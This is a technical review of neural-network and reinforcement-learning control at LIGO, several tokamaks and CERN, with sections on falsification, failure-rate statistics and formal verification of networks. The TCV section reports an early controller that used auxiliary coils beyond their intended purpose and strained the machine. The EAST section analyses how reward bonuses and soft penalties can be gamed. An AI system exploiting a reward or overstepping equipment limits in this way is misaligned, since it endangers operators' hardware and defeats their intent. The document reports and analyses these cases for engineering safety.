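| 5 December | 12.5 minutes | 0.79 | 0.025 | 11.3 | 33 |

The headline result comes from a 12.5-minute run in December, when the network cut the control noise in the observing band by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 at some frequencies. The remaining noise was below the design goal, which was a tenth of the disturbance caused by quantum fluctuations in the light. The August run was more than four times as long, but it reduced the noise only by a factor of about four.

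The mirrors' total pitch error about tripled in both runs. This was an acceptable trade, because 33 counts is roughly 80 billionths of a radian and the requirement is 250 billionths. LIGO's announcement that mirror motions were 30 to 100 times quieter is therefore correct only for the observing band.

Buchli and colleagues calculated that the measured commands' contribution to the gravitational-wave signal fell, but the runs did not show that the observatory could detect more. Other noise sources remain, including three similar loops, and Andric's slides list demonstrating an improvement in the instrument's sensitivity as future work.

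The journal corrected Buchli and colleagues' article on 24 October 2025. The notice lists a restored reference, a duplicated affiliation and a wrong experiment date, but no change to the results. It doesn't specify which date was wrong. The time stamps in the supplement match 8 August and 5 December 2024.

#### How much of the gain needed a network?

Engineers had designed the old controller by hand, so part of the improvement could have come from better optimisation alone. To check this, the team designed linear controllers using convex optimisation, which finds the best linear filter under given constraints. In simulation, these controllers performed about as well as the networks. The December network beat the linear controllers that used the same length of history, even though they were assisted by a second, stabilising controller.

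The team judged the optimised linear controllers unfit for the observatory because they reacted violently to short disturbances and were unstable on their own, so their output could grow if the loop was interrupted. The network reacted much more gently, which the team attributes partly to its built-in output limit. Andric notes that it also took longer to settle and left a slow oscillation afterwards. A better linear controller may exist, because the constraint that kept the linear designs stable when the resonance shifted was stricter than necessary. The 30-fold figure compares the network with the controller LIGO had at the time, and the network's advantage over the best possible linear design is probably smaller.

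### What the trial left open

*Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, a DeepMind article by Tracey and Buchli (2025), reports that the controllers worked as well on hardware as in simulation. That holds above about 0.1 Hz, but at lower frequencies the December run differed from the simulation. Andric's slides report excess motion there and the need for a better model.

The simulator's use of Gaussian noise is another weakness, because such noise almost never contains the rare large disturbances, such as small earthquakes, that LIGO expects its controllers to survive. The simulated tests partly made up for this with short bursts that imitated glitches from the real instrument. At the observatory, the network ran only under normal ground motion, and Andric lists reliable operation in noisier conditions as future work.

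The network's command had far lower average noise than the old controller's, but it was also less steady, with weak bursts above about 5 Hz. The standard search for merging black holes works best when background noise is Gaussian and keeps the same strength over time. Bursts cause more false alarms, so astronomers have to require a stronger signal. Buchli and colleagues expect no harm at the current sensitivity, but say that the bursts might matter in a quieter detector and that they cannot yet estimate the effect. In an FMEA table, this would be a failure that damages only the measurements. LIGO records the network's commands along with its other data, so analysts can check whether a suspicious signal coincided with a burst.

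Nobody appears to have reported routine use so far. In the autumn of 2025, the technology news site GeekWire described trials lasting days as the next phase. Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist on the team, told the site that it was legitimate to ask whether the network would misbehave after a year of running, and that the same worry applies to classical controllers. In November, Andric still listed a demonstration in daily operations as future work and said most of the tests lasted about 15 minutes. *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, the abstract of a 2026 talk by Buchli, calls the noisier control "currently operational".

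### Searching for a run that fails

The LIGO team chose their simulated disturbances in advance. In falsification, a computer instead searches for a run that breaks a stated requirement. The engineer first turns the requirement into a number that is positive when a run passes and negative when it fails. The program runs the simulation repeatedly, changing the disturbance and keeping the changes that lower the number. If the number becomes negative, the program has found a counterexample, which the engineer can replay.

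Random testing can easily miss such cases. For example, the water bath loop is stable with a gain of K = 8 and a thermometer reading that arrives one minute late. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by up to ±0.1 °C, and the water must stay within 0.5 °C of its settling point. If the error changes randomly each minute, the water typically strays by about 0.1 °C, and thousands of simulated hours may pass without a violation. But the loop tends to oscillate with a period of about six minutes, so if the error changes sign every three minutes, the swings build up to nearly 0.6 °C. A search would move towards this pattern because each step towards it shrinks the remaining margin.

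A search would also have suited LIGO's bursts, since three numbers describe each burst's strength, frequency and length in cycles. The team's range of frequencies began at 3 Hz, just above the unstable resonance at 2.3 Hz. A short burst at 3 Hz contains some motion at 2.3 Hz, but a search over a wider range would probably have found the resonance quickly.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) speeds up falsification by first ruling out behaviour that cannot fail. It was tested on conventional control code for two simulated plants, a car engine and a water tank operated by a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs most industrial control code. Control code takes one of several branches at every step, so three branches over 20 steps give about 3.5 billion possible sequences. The method groups similar sequences and calculates limits on what the plant could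 do in each group. It then discards every group that is certain to meet the requirement and searches the rest for failures.

Tsujio and colleagues report that this sped up the search by up to 98.27% and revealed violations that other methods missed. The calculation requires a neural-network model of the plant and a known limit on that model's error. The method would need changes for a learned controller, because a large network does not divide neatly into a few branches.

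Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which controls the disturbances and earns a reward for making the system fail. Unlikely disturbances reduce that reward, usually in proportion to the logarithm of their probability. In a test of a mirror's controller, a failure caused by a slightly unlucky sequence of ordinary ground motion would earn more than one that needs an earthquake and a broken sensor at the same time. This helps engineers decide what to fix first, if the probabilities they gave the program are realistic.

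Neither method can show that a controller is safe. A search that finds no failures may have missed them. The simulation gap also remains, so even a perfect search of LIGO's model would have missed a problem caused by the upper suspension stages.

### How much a clean run is worth

Hours on the real instrument avoid the simulation gap, but they say little about rare failures. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

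P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

The chance of running n hours without a failure falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, which is just under 3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate λ is below 3/n. If the rate were higher, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Running time without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
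|---|---|
| 12.5 minutes | 14 per hour |
| 1 hour | 3 per hour |
| 3 days | 1 per day |
| 3 weeks | 1 per week |
| 3 million hours (342 years) | 1 per million hours |

One hour without a failure is thus compatible with an average of one failure every 20 minutes. It can show that a controller is not hopelessly unstable, but it provides almost no evidence about failures that happen once a month. At the other end of the table, one failure per million hours is in the range that safety standards set for protective functions, and no single instrument could run long enough to demonstrate it. If one failure occurs in n hours of testing, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so demonstrating the same rate takes a longer test.

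The LIGO network does not need to meet such a target, because it is not a protective function and its most likely serious failure is a lost lock. At 30 to 90 minutes per recovery, one extra loss a day would take up 2 to 6% of observing time. Three days without a loss would rule out a rate above one a day, and three weeks without one would rule out a rate above one a week. Trials lasting days or weeks would therefore be long enough to show whether the quieter control is worth the lost time. LIGO also loses lock under its old controllers, so the team would have to compare the two rates.

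The bound applies only to the network and conditions that the team tested, as does an occurrence rating in FMEA. At LIGO, the test hours would have to include days when ground motion is high and periods when the mirrors are still warming up. The December network had a different structure and different rewards from the earlier one, so the earlier network's run of an hour or more does not count towards the December network's test hours.

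Simulation can supply the missing hours faster. Three million hours is about 10.5 million of the team's 1,024-second training runs, which is feasible with enough computers. But the resulting bound would apply only to the simulation, which always uses Gaussian ground noise and is inaccurate below 0.1 Hz.

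## What have fusion experiments shown about learned control?

A bad command can damage a tokamak, whereas a bad command to a LIGO mirror usually interrupts observing for an hour or so. A tokamak confines plasma, a gas hot enough to conduct electricity, in a ring-shaped vessel. A current that can exceed a million amperes flows through the plasma around the ring, and magnetic coils push on this current. A controller changes the voltage on each coil to keep the plasma off the wall and set the shape of its cross-section.

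A tall, narrow cross-section holds heat better, but it makes the plasma vertically unstable. If the plasma moves up slightly, the magnetic field pushes it up further, and without control its displacement z grows exponentially:

z(t) = z(0) e^(gt)

At an illustrative growth rate g of 200 per second, a plasma displacement of 5 millimetres grows to 5 centimetres in about 12 milliseconds. A controller that acts once a millisecond can issue about a dozen commands in that time to stop the motion, and a wrong command makes it worse. If the plasma hits the wall, the result can be a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma's heat and current that puts large electromagnetic forces on the vessel.

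Disruptions are common under conventional control too. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent discharges (single plasma runs) on EXL-50U, a compact Chinese machine, disrupted. Vertical displacement caused 77% of those disruptions. The disruption rate depends heavily on how operators run the machine. At JET, a large European tokamak, better operating methods cut it from about 15% to below 4%.

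Conventional controllers work in stages, as Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A computer first reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic sensor readings. The boundary is a line of constant magnetic flux, so the controller adjusts the coils until the flux at points on the desired boundary matches the flux at the plasma's edge, a method called isoflux control. The coil commands come from PID controllers, which add terms proportional to the error, its accumulation over time (the integral) and its rate of change. This loop runs 4,000 times a second, while a simpler one corrects the vertical position 20,000 times a second.

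### The first experiments

In 2022, Degrave, Felici and colleagues used a single neural network to control plasmas in TCV, a Swiss tokamak. They trained it by reinforcement learning in FGE, a simulator that calculates the balance of forces in the plasma and the currents in the coils and vessel wall. The network read TCV's magnetic measurements and commanded all 19 control coils (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*).

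Two years later, Seo, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning on DIII-D to avoid tearing instabilities. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin to form islands that leak heat, and the plasma may then disrupt. Unlike the TCV network, which had to hold a plasma in place, the DIII-D controller had to steer the plasma away from an instability before it began.

### The auxiliary coils

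A reward can leave out mechanical strain on the machine, as an early controller in the TCV project showed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, quotes Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project. He recalls that the first controller to hold the plasma did so for two seconds, using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. Using them this way put a lot of strain on the machine. The Swiss physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again because they feared that something would eventually break. The team removed those coils from the network's commands, retrained it and controlled the plasma without them.

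The earliest source for the story appears to be an interview with Riedmiller that Chauhan published in 2023. Riedmiller's account is first-hand but anecdotal. He doesn't name the coils or the discharge, gives no measurement of the strain, and describes a fear of damage rather than actual damage. It is unclear how the story fits with Tracey and colleagues' summary, in which the 2022 network commanded all 19 control coils. The coils the team removed may not have been among those 19, or the story may concern a different stage of the project.

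The mechanism is plausible, however. FGE models magnetic fields and electric currents, but not the metal supports that hold the coils. If the reward covered only the plasma, nothing in training could have taught the controller to avoid the strained coils. The physicists recognised the problem because they knew the machine. An STPA team that checked the commands coil by coil might have found it earlier.

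### Newer work

Subbotin and colleagues tested shape control on DIII-D, and Xing and colleagues tested vertical control on EXL-50U. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues trained a controller that helps engineers plan discharges for EAST, another Chinese tokamak, but have run it only in simulation (*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, 2026).

| | Subbotin and colleagues | Xing and colleagues | Adishchev and colleagues |
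|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | NSFsim | Model rebuilt from recorded discharges | NSFsim |
| Hardware runs | Two sessions; error statistics from 11 discharges | More than ten discharges, seven of them compared with PID | None |
| Error with the network | Boundary mostly within 1.2 cm | Typically 1–5 mm in height | About 2 cm in position, 8 cm at the X-points |
| Error with the conventional controller | Not given | Typically 1–5 mm in height | Not measured, but expected to be smaller |
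| Failed or aborted runs | Not given | None inside the test windows | 42% of 1,024 simulated runs did not hold the final shape to the end |
| Protection | Takeover late in the discharge; conventional vertical loop available | Voltage limit; short takeover, then return to the normal controller | Limits in the commands, the reward and the stopping rules |

An X-point is a place where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, like the middle of a figure eight. Field lines near it carry escaping heat to armoured plates, so an error there can send the heat to the wrong surface.

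### DIII-D: control from raw signals

Subbotin and colleagues built a network that takes the raw readings of magnetic probes, flux loops and coil currents, and sends commands to 18 shaping coils every 250 microseconds. It does this without reconstructing the plasma boundary. Most of the team work at Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg. A journal version appeared in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026.

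The simulator, NSFsim, models the transport of heat and particles as well as the magnetic fields, and the team added a model of DIII-D's power supplies. They varied the starting temperatures and coil currents and added sensor noise, a form of domain randomisation, which the LIGO team also used. Training one controller took less than a day on 512 processor threads.

In the first test discharge, the conventional vertical loop stayed on while the network controlled the shape for half a second. In the next, the team extended this to three seconds, although no training run had lasted longer than one second. They switched off the vertical loop partway through and saw no loss of quality. But the plasma was hotter than in training, and the network's total coil current was 15% too low to hold it at the target size. The plasma swelled until its outer boundary was much closer to the wall.

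On the real machine, the network's errors in plasma shape and position stayed below 2 cm at low pressure but grew as the pressure rose, because it had trained mostly on low pressures. The team had left external heating out of the simulator to save computing time, so the simulated plasma cooled during every training run. Before the second session, the team changed the simulator so that the pressure stayed constant within each run and varied widely between runs. The retrained controllers' errors did not grow in this way at the pressures tested.

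Another error remained in the position of the X-point, which the new controllers placed within about 0.4 cm horizontally but missed by about 4 cm vertically. The team attributes this to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training. They also think that differences between the simulator and the machine, rather than the network, now limit precision. The two errors are the most specific evidence on the simulation gap from any of the tokamak trials, because the team could trace each one to a particular simplification that more accurate training on the old simulator would not have corrected.

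The trial doesn't show whether the network controls the plasma's shape better than isoflux control, because the team published no comparison on the same target. The network took over late in each discharge, after the scheduled programme, which protected other experiments' data as well as the machine. This also meant that the network never had to start a plasma or bring one into shape.

Each of these controllers held one fixed shape. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a successor on 120 shapes from past DIII-D discharges, changing the target every quarter of a second. In simulation, its average boundary error was 2.0 cm on a shape outside the training set and up to 5.2 cm on extreme shapes, where the power supplies ran close to their limits. On DIII-D, it changed the plasma's shape twice. The team presents this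 as a qualitative demonstration and gives no error figure.

The team also trained the network to handle broken sensors. In every training run, each magnetic sensor had a 30% chance of being disabled, and the network received a disabled sensor's average value instead of its reading. This works for a sensor that staff already know is broken, and on DIII-D the team chose which sensors to exclude before each discharge. A sensor that fails during a discharge is harder to handle, because it may send a wrong value instead of the average until something detects the fault.

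### EXL-50U: vertical control

The vertical controller on EXL-50U has a much simpler task. It reads the plasma's height z and sets the voltage on one coil. The reward at each step is the reduction in the plasma's distance from the midplane:

reward(t) = |z(t−1)| − |z(t)|

The network used less coil voltage than the PID controller in all seven discharges that Xing and colleagues compared, which left more voltage in reserve for a large disturbance. The reward does not include coil voltage, so a retrained network might lose this advantage.

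To check their simulator, the team ran it with the machine's own PID settings. In a simulation of one recorded discharge, the plasma tended to escape, although the real plasma had stayed under control. The simulation matched the recording only after the team multiplied the simulated height reading by 2.3 and added realistic noise. A second discharge needed a factor of 2.6. The team fitted these factors to recordings, so nobody knows in advance which factor the next discharge will need.

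They then trained the network on one discharge and tested it in simulation on another. Its accumulated error, weighted toward later errors, was about twice that of a PID controller. Adding an integral term cut this to less than half the PID controller's error. Engineers use the same remedy in classical control when a model is inaccurate. In the water bath with K = 1, for example, the temperature settled at 29.1 °C, but an integral term would keep raising the heating until the water reached 30 °C. The comparison somewhat understates how well conventional control performs, because the simulated PID controller had a weaker integral term than the team reports for the machine, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds instead of 0.4.

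On the real machine, the team compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the network. PID always came first, so changes in the plasma over time could account for some of the difference. Both controllers held the plasma within a few millimetres in most discharges. These results provide little evidence about the cases that motivated the study, in which the plasma has X-points and swings by about 5 cm under PID control.

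In one discharge, the network controlled the plasma for 200 milliseconds. Halfway through, the plasma current began to ramp down, and the plasma drifted from its target with growing oscillations. This is distribution shift on real hardware, within a tenth of a second of good performance. The team's comparison with PID ends just before the ramp-down. They also treat large movements after the return to the normal controller as outside the test, so "no failures" applies only to the short windows. Even there, ten clean takeovers would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per takeover, at 95% confidence.

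*Observer-Based Model Predictive Control for Isoflux Regulation in the EXL-50U Spherical Tokamak* (Lu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other learned controllers for this machine. Guo and colleagues ran theirs on hardware to control the plasma's current and position. Ding and colleagues designed theirs for a more complicated plasma shape with an extra X-point, and tested it only in simulation.

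### EAST: shape control and scenario development

*Robust control design for multi-input multi-output plasma shape control on EAST tokamak* (2020) describes isoflux control with PID as the routine method of shape control on EAST at the time. In a 2026 *Nuclear Fusion* study, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to isoflux control there, under large, brief disturbances. Adishchev and colleagues cite the study in a list of demonstrations on both simulations and real machines, but they give no number of discharges or error figure, so it adds little to the hardware evidence here.

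Adishchev and colleagues built their own controller for planning discharges. Before a discharge, engineers design how the plasma's current, density and shape should develop, and they commonly retune a controller for each plan they simulate. The team trained one network to follow a family of plans. In these plans, the plasma starts small and round, touching the inner wall. Its current then rises to between 200 and 350 kiloamperes, and it detaches from the wall and forms two X-points.

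The network formed the X-points in 86% of the 1,024 simulated plans and still had them at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. Most failures occurred above 300 kiloamperes, where only 28% of runs lasted. The team believes many of those plans are impossible without extra heating. They describe everything below 300 kiloamperes as reliably reachable, but about a quarter of those runs lost the final shape before the end. The choice of measure can also change which controller looks better. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, used an automated research system to build a tokamak controller that beat its baseline on survival but not on precision over the full run.

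The team added a bonus to the reward for every step after the plasma had detached from the wall, because a network could otherwise score well without ever trying to detach it. The trained network then stretched the plasma much faster than the plan specified. The team argues that faster stretching makes the transition smoother and more stable. That may explain the behaviour, but an earlier transition also brings more bonuses, and the published runs don't show which explanation is right.

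The stopping rules require a safety factor above 2 at the plasma's edge. The safety factor is the number of times a field line goes around the ring the long way for each turn the short way. The rules set no minimum for the centre, where the three example runs settled at 0.5 to 0.6. In a real tokamak, a central value below 1 commonly sets off repeated collapses of the hot core, so an engineer would have to check whether such a plan could work before using it.

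### Penalties and hard limits

Adishchev and colleagues' set-up is also useful for comparing three ways to enforce a limit. First, the network's commands cannot raise a coil's current above its rated 12.5 kiloamperes. Second, one component of the reward penalizes currents close to that rating. It is 1 until the most heavily loaded coil reaches 95% of its rating, then falls linearly to 0.05 at 100%. Third, the simulated run stops if, for example, the currents in the central coils drift too far apart.

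The reward is a weighted average of the components r, with weights proportional to e^(−5r), so the lowest component counts most. For example, if there were only two components, with a coil at 95% of its rating scoring 1 and the shape scoring 0.4, the reward would be 0.43. If the policy raises the coil to 97.5%, the coil score drops to 0.53. But if the extra current improves the shape score to 0.5, the reward rises to 0.51. Training would therefore push the policy into the range that the penalty was supposed to keep it out of.

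Stopping the run is a stronger deterrent because the policy loses all its later rewards. But the team sets the discount factor γ to 0.99, so those rewards are together worth at most 100 times the largest reward for a single step, and training may still produce a policy that runs a small risk of stopping for a large enough gain. The stopping rule also gives no protection after training, because the plasma in a real machine continues unless a separate system shuts it down.

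A limit on a controller's commands holds whatever weights training produces. On EXL-50U, the network outputs a value from −1 to 1, which the software converts to between −180 and 180 volts. Removing the auxiliary coils at TCV was equivalent to limiting their commands to zero. Such limits protect only against dangers that someone has identified, and they restrict the command rather than its effect. In the first DIII-D session, the plasma moved towards the wall even though every command was within the permitted range.

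### The case for conventional control

Conventional controllers already do much of this work. *A Novel Numerical Algorithms Optimization Method with Machine Learning Frameworks* (2026) reports that isoflux control on EXL-50U kept the plasma boundary within about 2 cm of most of its reference points for 350 milliseconds. The same study found that a control loop running once a millisecond was too slow to stop vertical displacements. A faster classical loop can address this, as at DIII-D.

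Classical design is also improving. Lu and colleagues developed a model predictive controller for EXL-50U that includes the coil voltage limits in its optimisation. It can plan around a limit, for instance by using other coils when one reaches its maximum voltage, whereas a PID controller computes a voltage first and then cuts it off at the limit. To make the controller fast enough, the team reduced the model from 538 state variables to 40 and estimated the variables that sensors cannot measure.

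Adishchev and colleagues tested the controller on FGE, a simulator more detailed than the controller's own model. Its error in the plasma boundary was 1.6 cm under normal conditions, lower than with PID or another classical controller, and 2.0 cm with sensor noise. It also took the plasma from touching the wall to having an X-point without retuning. They say classical systems handle this transition by switching between control laws.

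Lu and colleagues' controller has not run on the machine either, so its results, like a network's, may not carry over from simulation. Its guarantee covers only the voltages, because it minimises the distance to the wall but does not enforce a hard limit on it. Its calculations took 0.41 to 0.44 milliseconds on average, and at least 99% finished within the 1 millisecond available. At 1,000 steps a second, up to ten commands a second could still be late, whereas a small network needs only a few matrix operations per step.

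A third option is to let a network choose targets and leave the coils to classical controllers. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) tested this on TCV in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*. They argue that networks trained by reinforcement learning to command coils directly raise concerns about transfer from simulation to the real machine and about machine protection. They also argue that predictive control, which has already run on TCV, is limited because its model is accurate only near the target shape.

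A network tested in the TCV experiments takes the desired plasma shape and an estimate of conditions inside the plasma, and calculates what the current in each shaping coil should be. Classical controllers then produce those currents, stabilise the plasma vertically and enforce the operating limits. This gave more accurate shapes than the standard procedure, in which engineers calculate the coil currents before the discharge. The comparison doesn't show that the network is better than a controller that corrects the shape in real time, because the network receives no direct measurement of the shape error.

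This arrangement lets engineers add checks on the network's output before it reaches the power supplies. If that output would drive enough current through a coil to strain the machine, the classical layer could block it, provided that someone had programmed in the limit.

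## Can a network's outputs be proved to stay within limits?

A cap on a controller's commands can enforce any limit that is a fixed number. On EXL-50U, the cap keeps the network's commands at or below 180 volts whatever its weights are, so that limit needs no proof. But many limits depend on the situation. A cooling tower's fan, for example, may have to run at 60% speed or more in one mode and stay off in another. Static verification can prove that a network's outputs stay within such a limit for every reading in a stated range. The proof covers only the network's inputs and outputs, not the plant it controls.

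The claim to prove has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs that matter and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the water bath, X could be all readings between 55 and 100 °C, and Y would contain a single command, zero heating.

One bad input disproves the claim, but testing can prove it only by covering every input in X. Fernández Adiego gives the example of a program with four inputs in *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*. If each input is either on or off, there are only 16 combinations to test, but if each is a 16-bit whole number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take nearly 600 million years at a thousand tests a second.

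### Bounding the output

Many of the networks that engineers verify consist of ReLU neurons. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a very small network with two such neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and y must not exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries the whole range of x through the network one step at a time. The quantity 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, so this method does not prove that y stays within 1.5.

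In fact, y never exceeds 1. The interval [0, 2] is an over-approximation because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although one is always zero when the other is positive. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 lets the method prove the limit. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first neuron contributes nothing and y is at most 1. In the upper half, the second neuron contributes nothing and y is again at most 1.

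A more refined method tracks how each neuron depends on x. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. This line equals x for the first neuron and 1 − x for the second. The sum is therefore at most x + (1 − x) = 1, and the proof needs no split. In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, so the tool usually has to split as well.

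### Exact methods and their cost

Optimisation methods describe the network exactly. A ReLU neuron is either on, with its output equal to its input, or off, with an output of zero. An engineer can represent this choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For an input z between −1 and 1 and an output v, four conditions are enough:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ a, v ≤ z + 1 − a

The conditions force v = z if a = 1 and v = 0 if a = 0. A solver then finds that the largest y satisfying the conditions for both neurons is 1.

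A logic solver starts from the opposite claim, that some x between 0 and 1 gives y > 1.5, and checks whether it leads to a contradiction. If only the first neuron is on, y > 1.5 requires x to be above 1.25. If only the second is on, it requires x to be below −0.25. If both or neither are on, y is 0. No x between 0 and 1 gives y > 1.5 in any of these cases, so the limit holds. Programs that combine logic with arithmetic in this way are called SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories".

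Two neurons have four on–off patterns, 32 neurons have about 4.3 billion, and 300 have about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most patterns many at a time, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Branch and bound limits this growth by combining quick bounds with splitting:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole of X. If they lie inside Y, the proof is finished.
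2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample.
3. If the search finds none, split X into parts, or consider one neuron separately as on and as off.
4. Repeat for each part.

Imperfect splits can still prove a limit. In the small network, a split at x = 0.4 gives upper bounds of 1 and 1.2, which is enough to prove a limit of 1.5. A limit of 1.1 would need another split, and the number of splits tends to rise as the limit approaches the true maximum. If the limit were 0.9, the claim would be false, and the search would find the counterexample x = 0, where y = 1.

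A verification tool is sound if it never reports that an unsafe network is safe, and complete if it always reaches a decision when given enough time. A tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, as the first attempt at the small network showed. Branch and bound can make it complete for ReLU networks because only linear equations remain once every neuron is fixed as on or off. Fink and colleagues write that branch and bound restores "soundness", but under these definitions it restores completeness. In practice, every tool has a time limit, so even a complete one can still end without an answer.

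### The CERN cooling towers

In 2023, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues applied several of these methods to a controller for the Large Hadron Collider's cooling towers (*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*). To their knowledge, this was the first attempt to verify a neural-network controller written as a PLC program.

Hot water enters a cooling tower from the top and air enters from below. The tower sprays the water with the fan running in ventilation mode and with the fan off in showering mode. A third mode, bypass, uses a separate valve. The controller must choose the mode and fan speed that keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using the least energy. Model predictive control can do this, but it needs more memory and computing power than a small industrial computer may have, so a network was trained to imitate it.

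The network had three temperature readings as inputs, four hidden layers of eight neurons each, and two kinds of output, a mode and a fan speed. It was a preliminary version, never the one intended for production, and the team wanted the verification to help them find a better one. They checked six properties:

- **Mode reachability:** each of the three modes can occur.
- **Fan-speed reachability:** the speed can fall in each of four ranges, 0–20%, 20–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%.
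- **Fan-speed limit:** in ventilation mode, the fan always runs at 60–100%.
- **Monotonicity:** if the tower is in ventilation mode and all the temperatures rise, it stays in that mode.
- **Softmax overflow:** the outputs of the softmax, a final step that turns the scores for the modes into positive shares, never become negative. The team took a negative value as a sign that a number had grown too large for the computer.
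- **Robustness:** a slight change in the inputs does not change the mode.

The team used three tools. PLCverif translates the PLC program into a graph of its steps and passes the graph to a model checker, which explores every possible run of the program. Z3 is an SMT solver, and nnenum is a specialised verifier for ReLU networks. Times are in seconds on a desktop computer. Rows that cover several questions give the mean and standard deviation.

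| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability | 4,932 ± 5,908 | 454 ± 88 | under 1 | Yes |
| Fan-speed reachability | 6,162 ± 5,909 | 1,741 ± 1,588 | under 1 | Yes |
| Fan-speed limit | 2,469 | 1,049 | not possible | Yes |
| Monotonicity | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Yes |
| Softmax overflow | 11 | not possible | not possible | No |
| Robustness | 3,517 | 2,820 | not possible | Yes |

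The fastest tool, nnenum, was also the hardest to use. The team had to transfer the weights by hand from the PLC code to a format it could read, leave out the softmax, and split the network in two because nnenum accepted only one output. Two other specialised verifiers failed because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. PLCverif was slow, but it worked on the program that the PLC would run and could express all six properties, including robustness, which compares two consecutive cycles.

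#### Testing every combination

The team also tested every combination of inputs, which worked better on this network than PLCverif or Z3. Running all 273,921 tests took 288 seconds and covered all the properties at once. PLCverif would have needed almost 13 hours to check all the properties one after another, and Z3 would have needed more than three and a half hours for those it could handle.

Exhaustive testing was possible because the team restricted the temperatures to narrow ranges and one decimal place. The first reading ran from 20.0 to 25.0 in steps of 0.1, which gives 51 values, and the other two had 41 and 131. With two decimal places, there would be about 261 million combinations and the tests would take more than three days. Adding a fourth input with 100 possible values would make the original tests take eight hours, and adding a fifth would make them take about a month.

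The tests don't cover a first reading of 25.1, or readings between two steps. PLCverif worked on the same rounded inputs, so its results don't cover them either. A PLC that rounds its readings the same way would never use the values in between, but the engineer would have to make sure that it rounds them.

#### What the counterexamples mean

The tool found counterexamples for five of the six properties, but only two of those five indicate a fault. For the two reachability properties, the team used the tool to try to prove that a mode or speed range never occurs, so a counterexample is the desired result, giving temperatures at which the mode or speed does occur. If a mode had no such counterexample, the controller could never select it, which would probably be a design error.

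The robustness counterexamples were unavoidable, because any controller that chooses between modes has a boundary where a tiny temperature difference changes the choice. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest using these counterexamples to map the boundaries, so a control engineer can check whether they are sensibly placed.

The counterexample to the fan-speed limit is a set of three temperatures at which the network selects ventilation but sets a fan speed outside the permitted range. The fault is real, because the team saw the same violation when they entered the temperatures into Siemens's PLC simulator, which runs the actual PLC program. The published account is inconsistent about which tool found the counterexample, but this does not affect the simulator result. According to the text, nnenum found it, but the table of results lists this property as one that nnenum could not check because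 it involves both the mode and the speed. The text is probably wrong, since the same paragraph describes replaying counterexamples from PLCverif.

A line of ordinary PLC code could contain this fault by raising the fan to 60% whenever the network selects ventilation, and the limit would then hold for any network. The monotonicity fault is harder to fix. In that counterexample, the controller fails to choose ventilation even though the temperatures are higher. A simple limit on fan speed cannot prevent this because the mistake is in the choice of mode, so the engineers would have to retrain the network or write their own rule for when ventilation is compulsory.

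The team advised using PLCverif for as long as it can handle the network, then switching to a specialised network verifier and replaying the results in a simulator. Replaying catches false alarms, because the simulator will not reproduce a counterexample that arose from a translation error, but it cannot catch a false proof, because a proof supplies no input to replay.

### Progress since 2023

In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues rated the main methods for use at CERN. The ratings for a network on its own, and for model checking, were as follows:

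| Method | Proves limits | Finds violations | Copes with large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagating sets, such as intervals | Sometimes | Yes | Well |
| Optimisation and SMT solvers | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Search for counterexamples | No | Yes | Very well |
| Model checking | Yes | Yes | Very poorly |

The "yes" for finding violations by propagating sets is generous, because in the small network the interval [0, 2] crossed the limit of 1.5 although no violation existed. The low rating for model checking fits the cooling-tower results, where PLCverif needed hours for 32 neurons. However, model checking is the only one of the four methods that the review rates as suitable for the whole feedback loop. The best current tools combine the first three methods, and according to the review they have verified networks with tens of thousands of ReLU neurons.

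The review also mentions an ongoing CERN study of the robustness of a network that helps align crystal collimators, which use a bent crystal to deflect stray particles out of the beam. The review gives no results from this study.

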